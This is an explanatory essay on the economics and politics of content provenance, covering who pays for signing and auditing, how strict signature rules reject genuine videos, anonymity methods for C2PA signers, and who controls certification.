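While few people sign their videos, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a video is fake. If nearly everyone signed theirs and a bystander with an old phone filmed a minister taking a bribe, the minister could reasonably ask why the video had no signature. A signed video would raise the same doubt if a platform had removed its credentials, because viewers couldn't distinguish it from one that never had any.

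## Who pays for verification, and who is left out?

The bystander who filmed the minister could not have signed the video without a newer phone. Viewers can check a signature for almost nothing only because others have paid for secure chips, certificates and servers.

| Cost | Who mostly pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Secure chips and sensors | Buyers of phones and cameras | Everyone who sees the pictures |
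| Certificates and key protection | Makers of cameras and software | The makers and everyone who checks a signature |
| Independent security audits | Often nobody | Everyone who relies on the signatures |
| Archives of originals and dated hashes | Publishers and libraries | Later readers, courts and historians |
| Reporters on the scene | Subscribers, advertisers and donors | Everyone who hears the news, including rivals who rewrite it |

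Chips that sign photographs are the easiest to fund, because a phone maker can advertise the feature and include the cost in the phone's price. Audits are harder to fund. Suppose an independent audit of a popular verification tool would cost $200,000 and prevent $1 million of harm from forged pictures. If the tool's maker would bear only a tenth of that harm, the audit would save the maker $100,000, which is less than the audit costs, so the maker has no financial reason to pay for it. Thousands of readers would share the rest of the benefit, but each would gain too little to organise a collection and could benefit without contributing to one.

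C2PA's certification programme relies largely on what companies report about themselves. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk on the programme, explains that auditing was complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend independent security audits for certified products, and somebody would have to pay the auditors.

Sometimes one large beneficiary pays for everyone. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Adobe fully funds the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard and publishes free software for it. This funding helps small publishers, but they depend on Adobe continuing to find it worthwhile.

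Reporting is probably the most expensive item in the table and the hardest to protect from copying. A newspaper may spend $5,000 sending a reporter to a flooded town, and a rival can have AI rewrite the story within a minute. The rival then competes for the same readers without that expense. If enough newspapers stop sending reporters, the remaining articles may all repeat one press release.

### When is a check affordable?

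Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a model of which work people can afford to check. It concerns tasks done by AI agents, but the reasoning also applies to news. A task is verifiable when

c_H < B,

where c_H is the cost of a human check and B is the most that anyone will pay for one. The cost depends on the checker's wage w, the time t that it takes for the truth to come out, and the checker's experience S:

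c_H = w × t ÷ S.

A mistake in a computer program may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. An expert can often foresee the result without waiting for it, but experts charge more. If pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, someone with four times the experience earns eight times as much per hour. If they need a quarter of the time, the check costs twice as much.

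Provenance reduces the part of c_H spent tracing where something came from. Suppose a picture desk receives 1,000 pictures and will spend up to $30 checking each one. Tracing a picture's origin costs $20, and checking what it shows costs between $0 and $100, spread evenly across the pictures. Without provenance, the desk can afford to check only the 100 pictures whose content costs less than $10 to check. If signatures make the origin check almost free, it can afford to check about 300.

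Raising the budget to $50 would have the same effect as the signatures, and doing both would bring the total to 500. Catalini and colleagues therefore want companies to be liable for the harm their unchecked AI output causes, to give them a reason to spend more on checks. The researchers also want governments to fund shared test data and records of past failures.

Provenance helps much less if few pictures have it. If only 50 of the 1,000 are signed, the desk can check about ten more pictures than before, instead of 200 more.

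The model also includes the cost of training checkers. People gain experience by doing routine work, and AI is taking over much of that work. In the simplest version, if a profession's routine work falls by two-thirds and no other practice replaces it, experience eventually falls by two-thirds too. At the same wage, each check then costs three times as much. A newspaper that replaces its junior reporters with AI may save money for years before it runs short of editors who can spot a false story.

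Using AI to check AI would be cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the checker may share blind spots with the AI it checks. That is a good reason to test AI checkers against human ones, but not to avoid using AI checkers. Human checkers share blind spots too, and Catalini and colleagues assume in their model, rather than measure, how closely AI systems' mistakes match.

### When nobody pays for the check

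If checking costs more than the budget, Catalini and colleagues expect people to use the work unchecked and leave others to bear the risk. In *Civilizational Metamaterials*, Orban (2026) instead expects people to stop acting at all. Orban imagines an environmental agency that used to receive 200 permit applications a year and spend 40 hours on each. AI then helps consultants submit 2,000 a year that all look equally good. Reviewing them properly would take 80,000 hours instead of 8,000, so most applications wait, including the honest ones.

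Both can be right, depending on who bears the damage from a false claim. Suppose approving a sound application is worth $100 to the agency, 80% of applications are sound, and a bad approval does $1,000 of damage. If the agency bears all of that damage, approving an unchecked application gains it $80 on average and costs it $200, so it waits. If it bears only a tenth, the average cost falls to $20 and it approves everything. Without checks, honest applicants are held up in the first case, and the public bears the rest of the damage in the second.

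### Would a public ledger help?

Catalini and colleagues argue that cryptographic ledgers such as blockchains are the easiest way to share provenance between strangers. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single operator can quietly rewrite it. The same network could carry payments between AI agents and receipts showing which model did the work and who approved it. They also worry that without open networks, a few technology companies would own the ledgers and could charge everyone to use them.

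The MIT Sloan faculty profile *Christian Catalini* lists him as the founder of MIT's Cryptoeconomics Lab, a co-founder of Lightspark, which builds payment systems on Bitcoin, and a co-creator of Diem, the digital currency that Facebook once planned. His work in this industry is a reason to ask whether something simpler would do the job, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Something simpler than a blockchain would often be enough. A blockchain ledger can show that an entry existed on a certain date and that nobody has changed it since. A trusted timestamping service can show the first, and a public log that several independent organisations monitor can show both. A blockchain is most useful when people can't agree on who should run the log.

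None of these systems checks whether the data entered into it is true. If a factory's owner enters a false pollution reading, the ledger will preserve it. A sensor could enter the reading automatically, but the owner could put the sensor in a bucket of clean water. Even with a permanent record, someone still has to pay for a person to visit the factory.

Permanent records can also be harmful. A witness who registers a video on a blockchain may want to delete the entry after learning that the police are looking for whoever made the video, but most blockchains are designed so that entries can't be deleted.

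### How many true videos would a strict rule reject?

Suppose a website receives 10,000 videos of a protest, of which 9,000 are genuine and 1,000 are fake. It accepts only those with a valid camera signature, which 1% of the fakes have. The rule then stops 990 fakes. How many genuine videos it also rejects depends on how many people sign theirs:

| Genuine videos with a signature | Genuine videos accepted | Genuine videos rejected | Genuine videos lost per fake stopped |
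|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 8,550 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 8,550 | 450 | 0.5 |

When 5% are signed, 98% of the accepted videos are genuine, but so are about 90% of the rejected ones. The rule therefore looks excellent only to someone who sees just the accepted videos. It is better than accepting everything only if accepting a fake does more than 8.6 times as much harm as rejecting a genuine video.

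As a middle course, the site could use signatures to accept some videos immediately and spend its money checking the rest. At $2 per video for four minutes' work, it could have people check 500 unsigned videos for $1,000. About 450 of them would be genuine, as many as the site could identify from signatures.

A strict rule can also change whose account people see. Suppose 100 police officers and 1,000 protesters each film one video of the same event. If 80% of the officers and only 2% of the protesters have cameras that sign their videos, the site accepts 80 videos from police and 20 from protesters. The police made about 9% of the videos but supply 80% of what viewers see, even though every accepted video is genuine.

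### People who can't sign

*Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, a 2019 report by the human rights group WITNESS, warned that verification tools might leave out people with older or less common hardware. It also warned that the tools wouldn't work on phones whose owners had removed the manufacturer's restrictions.

WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) argues that a large share of online content will never have traceable provenance, because some of it is older than the technology and some comes from tools that don't support it. The group fears that people will believe one journalist's picture and reject another's because only the first had the right equipment. It says nobody should automatically trust content with provenance or discredit content without it.

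WITNESS isn't opposed to signed photographs, but it wants witnesses to be able to prove a video is genuine without everyone else having to do the same. Gregory says he and his colleagues began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, partly because people kept claiming that real footage from places like Syria was fake.

World Privacy Forum found that a missing C2PA record can count against content in systems that use C2PA data to judge trustworthiness. In principle, a missing record should not count for or against content, and the survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as "silent when absent". World Privacy Forum also reports that one camera maker planned to offer C2PA only to selected media outlets, which would need a separate licence. Under that plan, a freelancer with the same camera would have had no way to sign their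 images.

In court, too much caution about possible deepfakes can exclude important evidence, while relying on a deepfake can discredit a whole trial, according to an article in Just Security.

Besides better equipment, training can help. Hamilton and Okeowo (2025) describe how training helped Rohingya people preserve evidence of genocidal violence and make it more useful. In Nigeria, by contrast, government officials spread disinformation about human rights defenders who had documented police violence. Signed videos might have helped the defenders answer a charge of fabrication, but officials could have kept repeating it. Hamilton and Okeowo want verification tools to reach the communities that need them most, which means paying for training and support as well as software.

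### Signing without giving a name

Some people own a phone that can sign content but would be in danger if anyone traced the signature to them. C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms, quoted by World Privacy Forum, that governments might misuse the system. A government could also require people to attach their legal names to what they publish. A July 2026 WITNESS report describes seven scenarios in which provenance systems could enable surveillance, profiling or the disclosure of someone's identity.

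Signatures don't have to work this way, and Apple's reference images already keep the photographer's identity out of the public signature. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, gives the example of a photographer who wants to prove membership of a news agency without revealing which member took the picture. The agency doesn't want to know either, because a court could then force it to tell. Paquin compares four methods:

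| Method | Can viewers link two pictures to one signer? | Can the certificate's issuer recognise it? | Does it work with C2PA now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One self-made certificate, reused | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signatures, which reveal only chosen facts about the signer | No | No | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof that an ordinary certificate is valid | No | No | Partly, since current software can't check the result |

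The first method suits an artist who wants to stay anonymous but show that several works have the same maker. It can't prove that someone belongs to an agency. Google uses the second method on Pixel phones, but Paquin notes that the issuer can still trace each certificate. The last two would protect the agency photographer, and Paquin has built prototypes of both.

Stronger anonymity makes it harder to remove fakes. If a camera has a flaw like Nikon's, and nobody can tell which anonymous pictures came from it, the issuer may have to withdraw trust from a whole group of cameras or let the fakes remain trusted. A picture can also reveal who took it. If a video shows a police station from a third-floor window across the street, the police can work out where the witness was standing without a certificate.

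### Who decides which keys count?

Certification authorities on C2PA's trusted list may issue certificates only to products that C2PA's programme has approved. DigiCert (2026), which issues these certificates, compares the process to product certification because a company has to pass a security evaluation and complete legal paperwork. Until the end of 2025, developers could buy a certificate from any authority and ask to join an interim list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*.

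The stricter process should keep out some careless or dishonest signers, but it also costs more. SSL.com, another issuer, explains in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that it gives certificates away because every extra layer of rigour adds cost. This helps small developers, although they still have to get their products approved. The independent audits that Golaszewski and colleagues want would add to the expense, so public funding for audits would be useful because it would improve security without making small developers pay.

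The companies on C2PA's steering committee approve its final specifications. In July 2025 the committee had eleven members, including Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the BBC, and Adobe's fee for its seat was $27,000. Several members also sell AI generators or run the platforms that display AI-generated content. C2PA (2025) says its list of approved certification authorities is open to any organisation that runs one and meets the published requirements. That prevents arbitrary exclusion, but C2PA still writes the requirements.

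With reference images, Apple alone makes these decisions, so a government that wanted to discredit a particular set of pictures would need to pressure only one company.

Having several certifiers reduces this risk. Suppose there are five, each with a 2% chance of approving a given forger and a 30% chance of refusing a given honest applicant, perhaps because of where the applicant lives. If they make their decisions independently:

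| Rule | Forger gets approval | Honest applicant is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| One certifier decides | 2% | 30% |
| Approval from any one of five is enough | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| At least two of five must approve | 0.4% | 3.1% |

Requiring approval from two of the five certifiers is better in both respects than relying on one. But the advantage largely disappears if all five follow the same government's orders or copy one another's decisions. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026), which proposes a system for authenticating content from registered devices, therefore recommends spreading control across countries and limiting how much any one owner can hold. The drawback is that applicants have to deal with more than one organisation.

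Catalini and colleagues predict a different kind of concentration. If customers want insurance against mistakes in AI's work, only firms with a lot of money can offer it, so a few large insurers may decide which work counts as reliable.

### When a trusted institution signs a falsehood

A fair process for choosing signers doesn't guarantee that they will tell the truth. Orban argues that a corrupt institution with perfect signatures is more dangerous than an honest one with poor signatures, because valid signatures give false assurance. This is true if readers treat a signature as proof that a statement is accurate. But signing also creates evidence that can be used against the institution, because it can't later credibly deny making the statement.

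A public log strengthens that evidence. Orban points to SCITT, a proposed internet standard in which an institution submits signed statements to a log and gets a receipt for each. Old entries can't be replaced without anyone noticing. Suppose a ministry reports on Monday that a flood killed 40 people, then on Thursday that it killed 12. If both statements are in the log, anyone can find them and ask what changed, even if the ministry replaces the first figure on its website and denies having published it.

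The log still doesn't show which figure is right, and the ministry could have signed 12 from the start. To find out, someone has to compare the figure with hospital records or visit the town. Orban suggests outside audits, separation of powers and competition between verifiers. All three cost money, and a government that pays its own auditors can cut their budget.

### Where strict rules are worth the cost

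A strict rule works best where honest people can easily get the proof and a fake would do great harm. A bank can refuse an unsigned instruction to transfer $50,000 because its customers already have a way to approve payments. If a genuine customer's approval fails, the bank can phone to check, which takes a few minutes. Accepting a forged instruction could lose the whole $50,000.

Footage of a massacre is different because no one can film the event again. A fake could also do great harm, but the person who filmed the real event may have had an old phone that couldn't sign the video, and may since have died or gone into hiding. A court would do better to treat a signature as one piece of evidence and pay someone to examine unsigned footage than to reject all of it.
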